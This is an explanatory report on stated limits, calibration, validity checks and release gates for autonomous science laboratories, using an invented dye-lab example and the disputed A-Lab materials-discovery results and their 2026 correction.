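# Operating envelopes and scope of validity for autonomous experimental systems

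## Why an automated experiment needs stated limits

An autonomous laboratory, which many researchers call a self-driving laboratory, combines robots, instruments and software to select experiments, perform them, measure and interpret the results, and use that interpretation to select the next experiment. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories to search for catalysts, battery materials, liquid formulations and proteins, usually because there are far more possible recipes than a person could test by hand.

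Every experimental result depends on conditions, such as the temperature staying in the intended range, the chemicals being fresh enough, and the sample not being too strong for the instrument. An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which a system's builders intend it to operate. People who run a laboratory by hand keep many of these limits in their heads. An autonomous laboratory works for hours or days with little human attention, so someone has to write the limits down in a form that software can check.

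### The closed loop

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the work of such a laboratory as a repeating cycle. Software represents what the laboratory has found so far, selects the next experiment and translates it into a protocol that machines can execute. The machines carry it out, and the software collects and analyses the data. A run is one experiment, from its plan to its reported result. A campaign is a series of runs towards one goal, in which earlier results determine later runs.

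Laboratories close this loop to different degrees. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, call a system piecewise if a person carries the data to the algorithm and its suggestions back to the equipment. In a semi-closed loop, data and suggestions pass directly between the two, but a person still takes the measurements or resets the apparatus. In a closed loop, nobody intervenes. The person in a piecewise system, they add, can filter out erroneous conditions and fix problems as they come up, but a closed loop has no one to do this.

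Automated experiments can run with little human attention. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials and whose best-known paper later needed a correction. Robots there mix, bake and scan powders past midnight, at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. When a rack jams, the system stops and alerts a sleeping graduate student, who logs in from bed. A run that finishes normally but produces a wrong number is harder to catch than a jam, which everybody can see.

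### An invented dye laboratory

One example will serve throughout. The laboratory is invented, and so are its numbers.

A robot mixes reagents, heats them and makes a dye. The software chooses the proportions of the reagents and a set point, meaning the temperature it asks the heater for, anywhere from 40 to 80 °C. Its goal is the highest yield of dye. The staff have declared three further conditions:

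- The true temperature of the liquid must stay within 2.0 °C of the set point.
- The absorbance of the sample must lie between 0.10 and 1.50, the range over which the staff have calibrated the instrument.
- No reagent may be more than 14 days old.

Absorbance measures how much light a sample stops. If light enters with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I, the absorbance is log₁₀(I₀/I). About 79% of the light gets through at a reading of 0.10, and about 3% at 1.50. In a clear, fairly dilute solution, absorbance rises in proportion to the concentration of dye, so the software can convert the reading into a yield. Above 1.50, so little light reaches the detector that stray light can distort the reading, and the staff have no evidence that the conversion still holds.

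Real systems have similar age limits. Volk and Abolhasani ran a droplet reactor that could work for a month without stopping or cleaning, but one of its chemicals degraded within two days. They therefore reported two lifetimes for it, two days unassisted and up to a month with someone making fresh stock.

### What a person at the bench notices

A chemist making this dye by hand would hold the vial up to the light and see whether it was cloudy. Suspended particles scatter light away from the detector, and a simple absorbance reading cannot separate scattered light from absorbed light, so cloudiness raises the reading and makes the yield look better than it is. The same chemist might see that a reagent had changed colour, or remember that the bottle had been open since last month, and use a fresh one. The chemist would throw the cloudy sample away, record the next one, and write very little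 of this in the notebook.

Automating an experiment can remove checks and conditions that scientists relied on at the bench. *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) draws on interviews with users and builders of biofoundries, which are automated biology laboratories. One interviewee used to open the incubator and know from the smell whether the yeast was healthy ("beer") or not ("garbage"). Another had always heated plates in a water bath, and pointed out that a plate may not sit flush on the robot's metal heater, which leaves a gap. A third had seen a new brand of pipette tip stop cells from growing, because manufacturers use different plasticisers. A paper's methods section is unlikely to include any of these details. *Notes2Skills* (2026), a project that turns lab notebooks into instructions for software agents, likewise treats the notebook as only a partial record of what scientists know.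 Nobody can recover the full list of conditions an experiment depends on by reading old protocols.

Automated equipment can record evidence of its own faults. The head of one industrial biofoundry told the interviewers that a failing pipette shows up as a sudden drop in its pressure trace. The customers had those traces but complained to their account manager instead of looking at them. In that case, the laboratory had the evidence but no rule connecting it to the result.

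In other cases the instrument records no evidence of a failure. According to NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, manufacturers have designed instruments for human operators for most of the past century. As Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS*, the OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot common in university laboratories, ships without liquid-level detection or any way to monitor whether it drew up or dispensed anything. A missed dispense therefore leaves no trace in its log. Some groups keep a person in the room for this reason. *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* describes ScatterLab, a system that makes nanoparticles and measures them with X-rays. Five experimentalists supervised it during four days at a synchrotron, and problems such as bubbles in the sample tube and samples out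 of line with the beam still required manual intervention.

### Safe is one thing, valid is another

Most automated equipment already has built-in limits, but they are usually meant to prevent accidents. The safety envelope is the set of conditions under which operation does not harm people, equipment or surroundings. It differs from the scope of validity, which is the set of conditions under which a result, method or model supports the claim someone makes from it. A run can be within the safety envelope but outside the scope of validity, or the reverse.

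A run in the dye laboratory might have a set point of 60 °C while the liquid is really at 64 °C because the thermometer has drifted. Nothing boils over and nobody is at risk, so the run is safe. But the yield goes into the record as the yield at 60 °C, and the run doesn't support that claim because it measured the yield at 64 °C.

An automated run can produce a good yield and still put people in danger. For example, a run at 70 °C might have fresh reagents, a steady temperature and an absorbance of 0.90, but if the extraction fan above the robot has failed, solvent vapour will collect in the room and endanger anyone who walks in to fetch the sample.

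*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines safety and calibration limits in one check. The software allows a command to heat to 80 °C only if the heater is free, the temperature is within its safe operating band, and the request is consistent with its calibration. If the heater could safely reach 80 °C but its thermometer was calibrated only up to 70 °C, the command would pass the safety test but fail the calibration test.

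The two kinds of limit also call for different responses. The machine must stop immediately if a run breaches the safety envelope, but it may be able to continue after a breach of validity, provided that anyone who uses the result accounts for the breach. Handling breaches of validity takes more than a list of limits. This report uses the term "assurance envelope" for the declared conditions together with the evidence for them, the records each run must leave and the rule for accepting a run.

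### Calibration, uncertainty and departures

In the 60 °C run, the software's setpoint was 60 °C, the liquid was at 64 °C, and the thermometer read close to 60 °C. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, call these the commanded, realised and observed conditions, and argue that a model of an experiment has to distinguish between them. When a signal changes, the reason may be the specimen, a drift in the apparatus or a fault in the measurement, and the signal alone is not enough to identify the cause.

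Calibration connects the observed condition to the realised one. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with known reference values to work out how to convert a reading into a true value. The conversion holds over the range the comparison covered, for as long as the instrument stays the same. Incubator vendors, for example, commonly recommend calibrating the sensors at installation and then about once a year. After a lapse, the display can keep showing the right temperature while the chamber is at another. Yang and colleagues class this as an implicit failure, which they consider more dangerous than an explicit one, where the device reports an error or drops out.

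Even a freshly calibrated instrument has some measurement uncertainty, which is how far the true value may plausibly lie from the reading, usually given as an interval with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the dye laboratory's thermometer shows 61.9 °C at a set point of 60 °C. The reading is within the limit of 62.0 °C, but unless the thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree, the liquid may well be above it.

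A departure is therefore any event in which a run failed to meet a declared condition, or in which nobody can show that the run met it. The 61.9 °C reading is a departure of the second kind, as is a run whose temperature log has a ten-minute gap. The result may still be correct after a departure, but it has lost the support it was supposed to have, and somebody has to decide what to do about it.

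### Errors that repeat

All of this also applies to a careful chemist with a water bath, but it matters more with automation, partly because automated systems repeat runs so many times. If every run shares a bias b and each also has a random scatter σ, the average of n runs is off by b plus a random part of about σ/√n. A hundred runs cut the random part to a tenth but leave b unchanged. If the dye laboratory repeated its nominal 60 °C run all night, it could get a precise value for the yield at 64 °C.

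A large campaign shows both kinds of error. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way of making protein outside living cells. Over six months the laboratory tested 29,527 reaction mixtures on 480 plates, with four copies of each mixture per plate. Early on, the scatter among copies was above 40% of the mean. Staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several, some to reduce precipitation and others to improve dispensing, and the median scatter fell to 17%.

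That problem was visible because it was random, but errors caused by incubation time are harder to see. The plan called for 20 hours, but the actual time could vary when the laboratory was busy. If a plate incubates too long, the results from all its wells can shift together, and the four copies may still agree. Standards and controls on each plate can expose such a shift, but GPT-5 did not receive the control results and actual incubation times until the fourth of the six rounds, by which point the laboratory had run 242 plates.

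### One bad result steers the next

In a closed loop, a wrong value also determines the next step. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an example in unusual detail in *La Agente Óptima*. They asked a language-model agent to run experiments on RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids and measures their contact angle. This is the angle at which the edge of a droplet meets a surface. The agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent with a contact angle of 65°.

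The campaign script recorded every failed run as an angle of 180°, about as far from the goal as an angle can be. The first failure was a recipe with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not mix from its stock; the actual limit was about 50%. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, two more runs failed at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, because a backlight had shifted slightly and the image software could no longer find the outline of the droplet. Nothing was wrong with the liquids, but the script entered 180° for these runs too, which gave the optimiser false evidence that a promising region was very poor.

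On review, the agent identified the 180° rule as the fault. It started a new campaign from the 18 valid observations. This time it retried a failed measurement up to twice and recorded no value if the retries failed. The best angle in that campaign was 68.1°, and a final run at the highest feasible ethanol content gave 67.8°. So the best recipe lay at the end of the range that the false values had pushed the search away from. This was one short campaign of 27 evaluations with no parallel campaign for comparison, so we can't determine how many runs the mistake wasted, though the mechanism is clear enough. The failure was also fairly lucky, because the software returned no angle. If the shifted backlight had instead produced plausible wrong angles, no retry rule would have caught them, and at RAISE's rate of about one measurement a minute, about sixty would have entered the data in an hour.

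*AI for Science in Space* (2026) distinguishes between a real negative result, an unreliable measurement, and an operational failure such as a blocked line. Scoring all three as poor outcomes teaches the optimiser a false relationship, while blaming every poor outcome on the hardware discards real information. A laboratory that sorts its results after seeing them can make either mistake, which is a good reason to state the limits beforehand.

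### The pull towards the edges

Optimisers tend to choose settings near the limits of the permitted range. Bayesian optimisation, a common method for choosing the next run in chemistry, fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result at each untested setting and gives a variance, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. A scoring rule then favours settings that look good or are still uncertain. With the usual kind of model, a Gaussian process, the variance is typically larger near the faces, edges and corners of the range, as Bånkestad (2026) explains in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*. This is because a setting on the boundary cannot have tested neighbours on every side, as one in the middle can. In the demonstration in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026), the early runs went to the corners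 farthest from the first observation, although the best setting was well inside the range. The tendency weakens as data accumulate, and starting with a scatter of random runs reduces it.

The more settings an experiment has, the larger the share of combinations with at least one setting near the edge of its range. If the outermost 5% at either end of a range counts as near the edge, that share is 1 − 0.9ᵈ for d independent settings. It is 10% for one setting, 19% for two and 52% for seven.

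In the dye laboratory, the software is likely to try 40 °C and 80 °C early. If the dye comes out of solution near 40 °C, the cloudy samples will read as high yields, and the search may settle there. The output also has a limit, because the calibration ends at a reading of 1.50. Better recipes make darker samples, so the readings get closer to that limit as the campaign succeeds.

A language model can design an experiment that is physically impossible to run as written. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 got access to new reagents and put so many in its recipes that the volume of water came out negative, as Joy Jiao of OpenAI recounts in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume than the design specified. If they added every reagent in its planned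 amount, each one was more dilute than planned, and the yields are for these diluted recipes.

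## The A-Lab case: 41 reported materials and a correction

In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Other chemists soon objected, and a critique published in March 2024 concluded that none of the products was new. In January 2026 the team published a correction that lowers the count to 36 and redefines "new". The critics called the robots' work impressive but disputed what anyone could conclude from the measurements, which is a question of scope of validity.

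### From prediction to powder

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose the targets for *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures and their calculated energies. They started with compounds that the database marks as "theoretical", meaning that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of structures found by experiment, has no entry for them. They kept those that the calculations predict to be stable or very nearly so, and dropped any whose composition appeared in a large set of published recipes or in a reference handbook. Of the 432 that remained, 146 would survive in air, and from these the team picked targets whose ingredients it could easily get.

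For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures identifies similar known materials and suggests their starting powders, which gives up to five recipes. Another model sets the temperature. Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dry the slurry, heat it for four hours, grind the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, a planning algorithm selects other ingredients or temperatures based on the reactions already observed. Misidentifying the product can therefore end the search for a target too early or misdirect it.

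X-ray diffraction works because a crystal is a repeating pattern of atoms. X-rays that scatter from its layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, so a plot of intensity against angle shows a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights on which atoms the layers contain. A powder with several compounds produces all their peaks in the same plot, and the software has to identify which compounds they came from.

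The A-Lab did this in two steps. First, a neural network trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements proposed a list of compounds. The software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, then took the most frequent answer and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Second, the software ran an automated version of Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern the proposed mixture should give and adjusts details such as crystal dimensions and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The proportions in the best match give the yield.

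### Atoms that share a site

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the most common problem begins before synthesis. It involves compositional disorder, in which two or more elements share one kind of position, or site, in a crystal's regular pattern. In common salt, for example, sodium and chlorine atoms alternate in a fixed pattern. If potassium replaces a quarter of the sodium, the potassium atoms are scattered at random over the sodium sites. In an ordered compound with the same formula, each element would have its own sites.

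Density functional theory, the usual way of calculating a crystal's energy, cannot easily handle a site occupied by a fraction of an atom. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered structures, which have a whole atom at every site. When the real compound is disordered, the database may hold a hypothetical ordered version. That version is labelled "theoretical" because no experiment has found it, so it looks like a new material.

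Mg₃NiO₄, one of the reported products, shows how X-ray diffraction can distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. In the predicted ordered structure, metal layers that are half magnesium and half nickel alternate with layers that are all magnesium. Because neighbouring layers differ, the X-rays they scatter do not quite cancel, and a peak appears near 21.1°. In a disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the X-rays cancel and the peak is absent, as it is in the A-Lab's pattern.

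The length of the crystal's repeating unit indicates its composition, because in a disordered mixture that length changes roughly in proportion to the composition, a rule known as Vegard's law. The length is 4.2140 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for pure magnesium oxide, 4.1718 for nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the A-Lab's structure file. The share of nickel is then (4.2140 − 4.2031)/(4.2140 − 4.1718), or about 0.26, close to the one in four that the formula requires. The recipe had produced the right composition, but Leeman and colleagues identify the product as one of a series of magnesium-nickel oxides that chemists have studied for many years.

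X-ray diffraction often cannot distinguish a predicted ordered compound from a known disordered one. X-rays scatter from electrons, and since a tin atom has 50 and an antimony atom 51, swapping them barely changes the pattern. The predicted ordered compound Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ should therefore produce almost the same pattern as a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. The scan range therefore limits which compounds the laboratory can identify.

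Leeman and colleagues counted 36 products in which, by the A-Lab's own analysis, the target made up more than half of the sample. For 24 of them, a disordered version was already known and they found no evidence of the predicted ordering, so they concluded that about two thirds of the successes were probably known materials. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, later built software to search for known disordered versions of predicted materials. Combining its matches with those that Leeman and colleagues had found by hand, they count 22 of 35 A-Lab targets that have one. A known disordered version makes disorder a serious possibility, but only the measured diffraction pattern, or some other test of the sample, can show which version the A-Lab made.

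The dye laboratory could make the same kind of mistake. Its software converts absorbance into yield as if the dye were the only coloured substance in the vial. If a side reaction made another compound that absorbs the same light, a reading of 0.90 would pass every limit the staff have declared and still overstate the yield. The staff would also need to declare the condition that the sample contains nothing the analysis cannot represent.

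### How good a fit has to be

Leeman and colleagues judged 18 of the 36 fits too poor to show anything about the structure or purity of the product. Many missed strong peaks altogether.

Software can score a refinement with a single number, such as the weighted profile residual:

R_wp = √( Σ w(y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w·y_obs² )

Here y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w gives more weight to the more certain measurements. A low value means that the two curves nearly coincide. But the sum does not distinguish between kinds of misfit. A slightly wrong shape on a tall peak, which is usually harmless, can add as much to it as a small peak missing from the model, which may mean that the compound is a different one. Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of such a score is enough by itself to show that a model is even roughly right.

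They wanted the analyst instead to try to explain the pattern with known compounds that could plausibly have formed, including unreacted ingredients, and to accept a new compound only if it explained the pattern better. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where the published fit left several peaks unexplained, they accounted for all the obvious ones with four known substances. Two were starting materials, and the others were BaSnO₃, at 44% of the weight, and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, at 21%. That last formula is the target's formula divided by two, with tin and zirconium sharing a site. On this fit, the sample did contain a disordered version of the target, but it made up only 21% of the weight.

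They had to reconstruct the data for their alternative fits from the published plots, which lowered its quality, and they do not present the fits as definitive. Still, the example shows a gap in the A-Lab's declared conditions. The Methods section sets the yield threshold at more than 50% of the sample and provides for manual analysis after a poor fit, but it does not define "poor" numerically. Since the yield is calculated from the fit, the 50% threshold is of little use when the fit is poor.

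### New compared with what

Yamazaki and colleagues point out that a structure is new only in comparison with some set of structures. The choice of set affects how many discoveries a laboratory can report.

Whether a compound counts as new depends on the date of the data it is compared with. Leeman and colleagues accept three of the A-Lab's products as probably correct: MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉. Other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, before the A-Lab paper came out. Google DeepMind, whose stability predictions the A-Lab team used as a cross-check, had taken its copy of the ICSD in 2021, and the compounds were new compared with that copy.

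Databases also have gaps and wrong labels. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports making 7 of 16 targets. Three of those seven had a similar structure in the ICSD, although the Materials Project classed them as theoretical. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tested 34 of their own predictions, having screened out known compounds mainly through the databases. Only a later, more thorough literature search found papers on three of the compounds they had made.

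Novelty also depends on the rule for deciding that two structures are the same. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new ordered compound, but the synthesis gave a disordered one. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt found that the disordered compound was already known and was in the model's training data. A search for the exact ordered structure would have missed it. A usable claim of novelty therefore includes the database, its date and the matching rule. The A-Lab paper did define novelty as absence from the ICSD, as its critics acknowledge, but its title and abstract said only "novel", which few readers would have taken to mean absent from one database.

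### The correction and the counts

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand for *Author Correction*, published on 19 January 2026, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. *Author Correction* confirms the A-Lab's conclusion for 36 of its 40 reported successes and finds the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. It also removes one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the compound had been in the training data by mistake. The researchers write that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and the paper's title no longer includes the word.

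The restated claim is narrower but still worth testing. If the software that proposes recipes has never been given one for a compound, making that compound shows that the software can work out a route itself. This holds even if a chemist had already made the compound, so the result is not evidence of discovery. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ was removed because it failed the narrower test too.

Several totals are in circulation, and two different sets of compounds happen to have 36 members.

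| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | The 2023 claim: 34 targets that made up more than half of their sample, and seven that made up less |
| 43 | The 41, plus two that staff obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand |
| 36 of the 43 | Targets above half of the sample, including the two made by hand; Leeman and colleagues use this set for their error counts |
| 40 of 57 | The 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which also leaves the list of targets |
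| 36 of 57 | The 40 without the four inconclusive compounds: the corrected result, or 63% |

The A-Lab did not obtain the remaining 17 of the 57 targets. The one-line summary above the corrected paper still gives 41 of 58. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports a 12% misattribution rate, which matches the drop from 41 to 36. That rate overstates what the re-analysis found, because four of the five compounds removed from the count are undecided and the fifth was removed for a reason unrelated to its diffraction pattern.

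### What the two sides still disagree about

The A-Lab team counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either the ordered target or a partly disordered version with the same overall composition and crystal structure. The team argues that the calculations cannot represent fractions of atoms, so an ordered entry has to stand for both. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, had defended the work on other grounds in December 2023. He said he had no doubt that a person could refine the data better, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

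Leeman and colleagues had argued that order matters. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can differ in their magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, and people often want a material for those properties. The correction has not ended this disagreement. In November 2026 Di Gianluca and colleagues still described the A-Lab's success rate as disputed and its definition of success as less strict than theirs. They count a prediction as successful only if the ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. Three of their 34 targets clearly met that standard, while ten formed disordered versions.

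These definitions account for much of the gap between 36 successes and none. When a powder contains a known disordered version of its target, the A-Lab team counts it as a success and the critics call it a rediscovery, though both can be right about what it contains. The two groups also disagree about some of the facts. Szymanski and colleagues now report that for each of the 36 they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. They manually compared the target with other known phases, much as the critics had asked, but still allowed disordered versions to count. Leeman and colleagues had matched several of the same patterns to mixtures of other known compounds. Refitting the same scans is unlikely to settle every case. Xu and colleagues recommend using independent kinds of measurement for ambiguous patterns, and counting attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed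 compounds separately.

The A-Lab has since changed its analysis. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes the lab's use of Dara, a program that searches two catalogues of known structures and ranks alternative sets of compounds by how well they fit the pattern. Of 1,035 samples in that project, the team excluded nine for poor refinement and 26 because the robots could not recover the powder. Human experts graded 1,950 of Dara's refinements on a three-level scale for *The Precursor Genome*, a dataset of A-Lab reactions, and the published data include their grades.

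## What an assurance envelope contains

The A-Lab's declared conditions gave no number for a poor fit, so its software had no limit to apply. An assurance envelope closes gaps of this kind before the first run. It is a document, at least partly machine-readable, with six parts:

- the claim that a run should support
- the conditions under which that claim holds
- the evidence for the limits in those conditions
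- the records that each run must leave
- the check that software applies to those records
- the rule for releasing the result

The dye laboratory has only an operating envelope so far. Its staff have declared a range of set points and three conditions, but they have not written down why the temperature limit is 2.0 °C rather than 3.0 °C, which file would prove that a run stayed within that limit, or what happens to the yield if that file is missing.

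An assurance envelope protects the result, while a safety envelope protects people and equipment, so the laboratory needs both.

The term "assurance envelope" is recent and has no standard definition. *MADS-CPS*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses it for what a laboratory declares in advance, and treats the check and the release rule as separate parts of a larger contract. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) instead uses it for the least resource-intensive set of existing evidence, such as old test results, that is enough to show that a change to a program preserves the required properties.

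### Claim, conditions and evidence

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) argues that a result should come with both the claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim it does not. For a self-driving laboratory, Li's supported claim is that the system made or optimised its targets under stated experimental and measurement criteria. The unsupported claim is that the product is new, reveals a general mechanism or is ready for use. The A-Lab's correction similarly narrowed "novel" to "new to the prediction platform". In the dye laboratory, a run can support the claim that one recipe gave a certain yield at 60 °C, but it can't show that the recipe is the best one between 40 and 80 °C.

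Identifying the conditions a result depends on takes work, and even a familiar condition needs careful wording. "The liquid must stay within 2.0 °C of the set point" can't be true of a whole run, because the liquid starts at room temperature. The staff have to say when the condition applies, for instance from the end of the warm-up until the heater switches off. They also have to say whether it applies to every reading or to the average, since a brief spike to 66 °C might not show up in an average over an hour.

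Evidence for a limit shows that the claim holds inside it. The absorbance limits already have some, because the staff calibrated the instrument from 0.10 to 1.50. For the 14-day limit, they would need yields from the same recipe with reagents of different ages. For the temperature limit, they would need evidence of how much the yield changes when the liquid is 2.0 °C off and how accurate the thermometer is. A limit without evidence may still be a sensible precaution, but the envelope should label it as a judgement so that nobody mistakes it for a finding.

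### Records, check and release

The check can use only what the run recorded. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist of what to record. It covers software versions, calibration files, units, thresholds and random seeds. For each run, it also covers the observations, the actions the software proposed, the actions it actually sent to the devices, what the devices returned, and any operator override. Clock offsets are on the list too. If the robot's clock is ten minutes ahead of the thermometer's, software will match each temperature to the wrong stage of the run.

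Checking only the final number can miss a change in how it was produced. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (Twist, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AutoMat study in which the system reproduced the expected accuracy of about 0.89 but used a different subset of the data and a different procedure. A record of the procedure could have exposed the change. The paper adds that even a complete record doesn't make a result valid, since it may accurately document a bad experiment.

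A check must therefore be able to return pass, fail or unknown. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) describes a system that controls which results of a computational analysis people may use. It blocks a result if a mandatory check fails, is missing, has no working code or crashes. Staff fix the target and the tolerances before the analysis starts, and no software agent can loosen them later to let a result through. People may use only the results on a release list, which the paper calls a manifest, even if output files exist for other results.

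In a test on 60 cases from two workflows with injected faults, fixed rules without extra validation released 37 invalid results, while validating every candidate released none. So a strict release rule does little good if its checks can't detect the fault. Using a language model inside the system to propose corrections and review releases made no measurable difference.

Acharya and colleagues also tried a release rule based on probability. Let λ_W be the cost of having no valid result, λ_I the harm from releasing an invalid one, and p the estimated probability that the result is invalid. Withholding costs λ_W. Releasing costs (λ_I + λ_W)p on average, because an invalid release does harm and still leaves the user without a valid result. If these are the only two options, releasing is cheaper when

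p < λ_W / (λ_I + λ_W)

If the harm is nine times the loss from going without, the threshold is 0.10. This rule also let no invalid results through and used 31% fewer validation steps than validating everything, though it released somewhat fewer correct results. But the estimates of p relied on a known mixture of injected faults. A new laboratory doesn't know how often its own faults occur, so it is better off starting with fixed checks.

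### The argument behind the limits

Evidence has to come with an explanation of how it supports a claim, and safety engineers write this explanation as an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 definition of an assurance case as an auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For driverless transport vehicles, the manufacturer makes a claim about the safety of the intended use, while the operator makes one about the actual use on its own site. The same division applies to laboratories. A supplier's certificate may show that a pipette dispenses water accurately at room temperature, but the dye laboratory has to show that it dispenses the laboratory's solvents accurately.

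In the dye laboratory, the argument from absorbance to yield depends on several conditions holding together. The instrument must read correctly, the calibration must convert the reading to a concentration, and nothing else in the vial may absorb or scatter the light. Goswami tested what happens when software treats each piece of required evidence as enough by itself. The software accepted insufficient evidence in 135 of 267 test problems. This shortcut fails wherever a conclusion needs joint evidence, so the number mainly reflects how many such problems the test set contained. But people can make the same mistake when they accept a long list of certificates that is missing the one item the rest depend on.

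Combined evidence can also be weaker than it seems. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering shared causes of failure and mismatched limits of validity. If the dye laboratory's staff calibrated both the heater's sensor and a second thermometer against the same faulty reference, agreement between the two would not show that either was accurate. The staff might also have calibrated the absorbance reading with solutions at 25 °C, while the robot measures samples that are still hot. Even if each calibration were sound under its own conditions, the evidence would not show that the absorbance readings are accurate for hot samples.

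Some of the evidence can't exist in advance. The staff can calibrate a thermometer before a campaign, but the temperature log of run 212 exists only after run 212. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) dealt with a similar problem in software that reconfigures itself. Engineers prepared the argument beforehand and left places in it for evidence that the system would produce while running. In an assurance envelope for experiments, the staff likewise make the general argument once, but completing it for each run requires that run's records.

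None of this shows that the list of conditions is complete. Goswami takes the required properties as given and treats finding them as a separate, unsolved problem. The dye laboratory could satisfy its three conditions in every run and still report false yields from cloudy samples, because none of them covers cloudiness.

### MADS-CPS

*MADS-CPS* proposes a contract for deciding whether a single run by an AI scientist is trustworthy enough for people to inspect it, replay it or authorise what comes next. Most evaluations measure what such a system can do, not whether people should rely on a particular run. The contract applies to whole runs because planning, sensing, coordination and irreversible actions in an autonomous laboratory affect one another within a run.

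The laboratory first declares its assurance envelope. A program called the conformance checker then determines whether the run left the required files and can be replayed. Replaying a run generally means feeding its record back through the software to see whether it produces the same decisions and results. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or something outside the record influenced the run.

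The contract also has verification modes for cases in which an auditor is not allowed to see everything. Suppose the dye laboratory belongs to a company that keeps its recipes secret. It could show the auditor the temperature logs but only a hash of the recipe file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. By comparing hashes, the auditor could confirm that the recipe file had not changed since the run, but not that the volumes in it made sense. Because access limits what the auditor can conclude, a certificate of conformance needs to include the verification mode.

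The last component is a gate before any irreversible step. The gate is "fail-closed", meaning it stays shut unless the checks pass, so a missing file or a crashed checker blocks the step just as a failed check does. In the dye laboratory, the robot takes one such step when it empties the vial into the waste after the measurement, because nobody can measure that sample again.

The gate needs current information. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends tying each approval to a specific target, a proposed change and the conditions under which the approval is valid, then checking these again just before execution. Otherwise, a run approved when a reagent was 13 days old could wait in the queue for two days and start after the reagent had passed its limit.

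*MADS-CPS* reports several studies of a version for robotic laboratories. The checker gave the expected verdict in all eight test cases with injected faults. In a separate experiment, every replay in the reported settings matched its original (a match rate of 1.00). A third study compared controllers, the programs that coordinate the work. Their outcomes agreed under normal conditions and, with normalised interfaces, under moderate stress, but diverged when coordination became harder. The paper concludes that software can still check whether a run is admissible after the controllers' behaviour and productivity have diverged. This matters to a laboratory that wants to change its scheduling software but keep its envelope.

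The eight injected faults were not a random sample of the faults that real laboratories encounter, because someone had to think of each one. Even with a random sample, eight correct verdicts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a checker that misses up to 31% of such faults (1 − 0.05^(1/8)). The replay result is also limited, because a run with a drifted thermometer replays perfectly from the wrong readings in its record.

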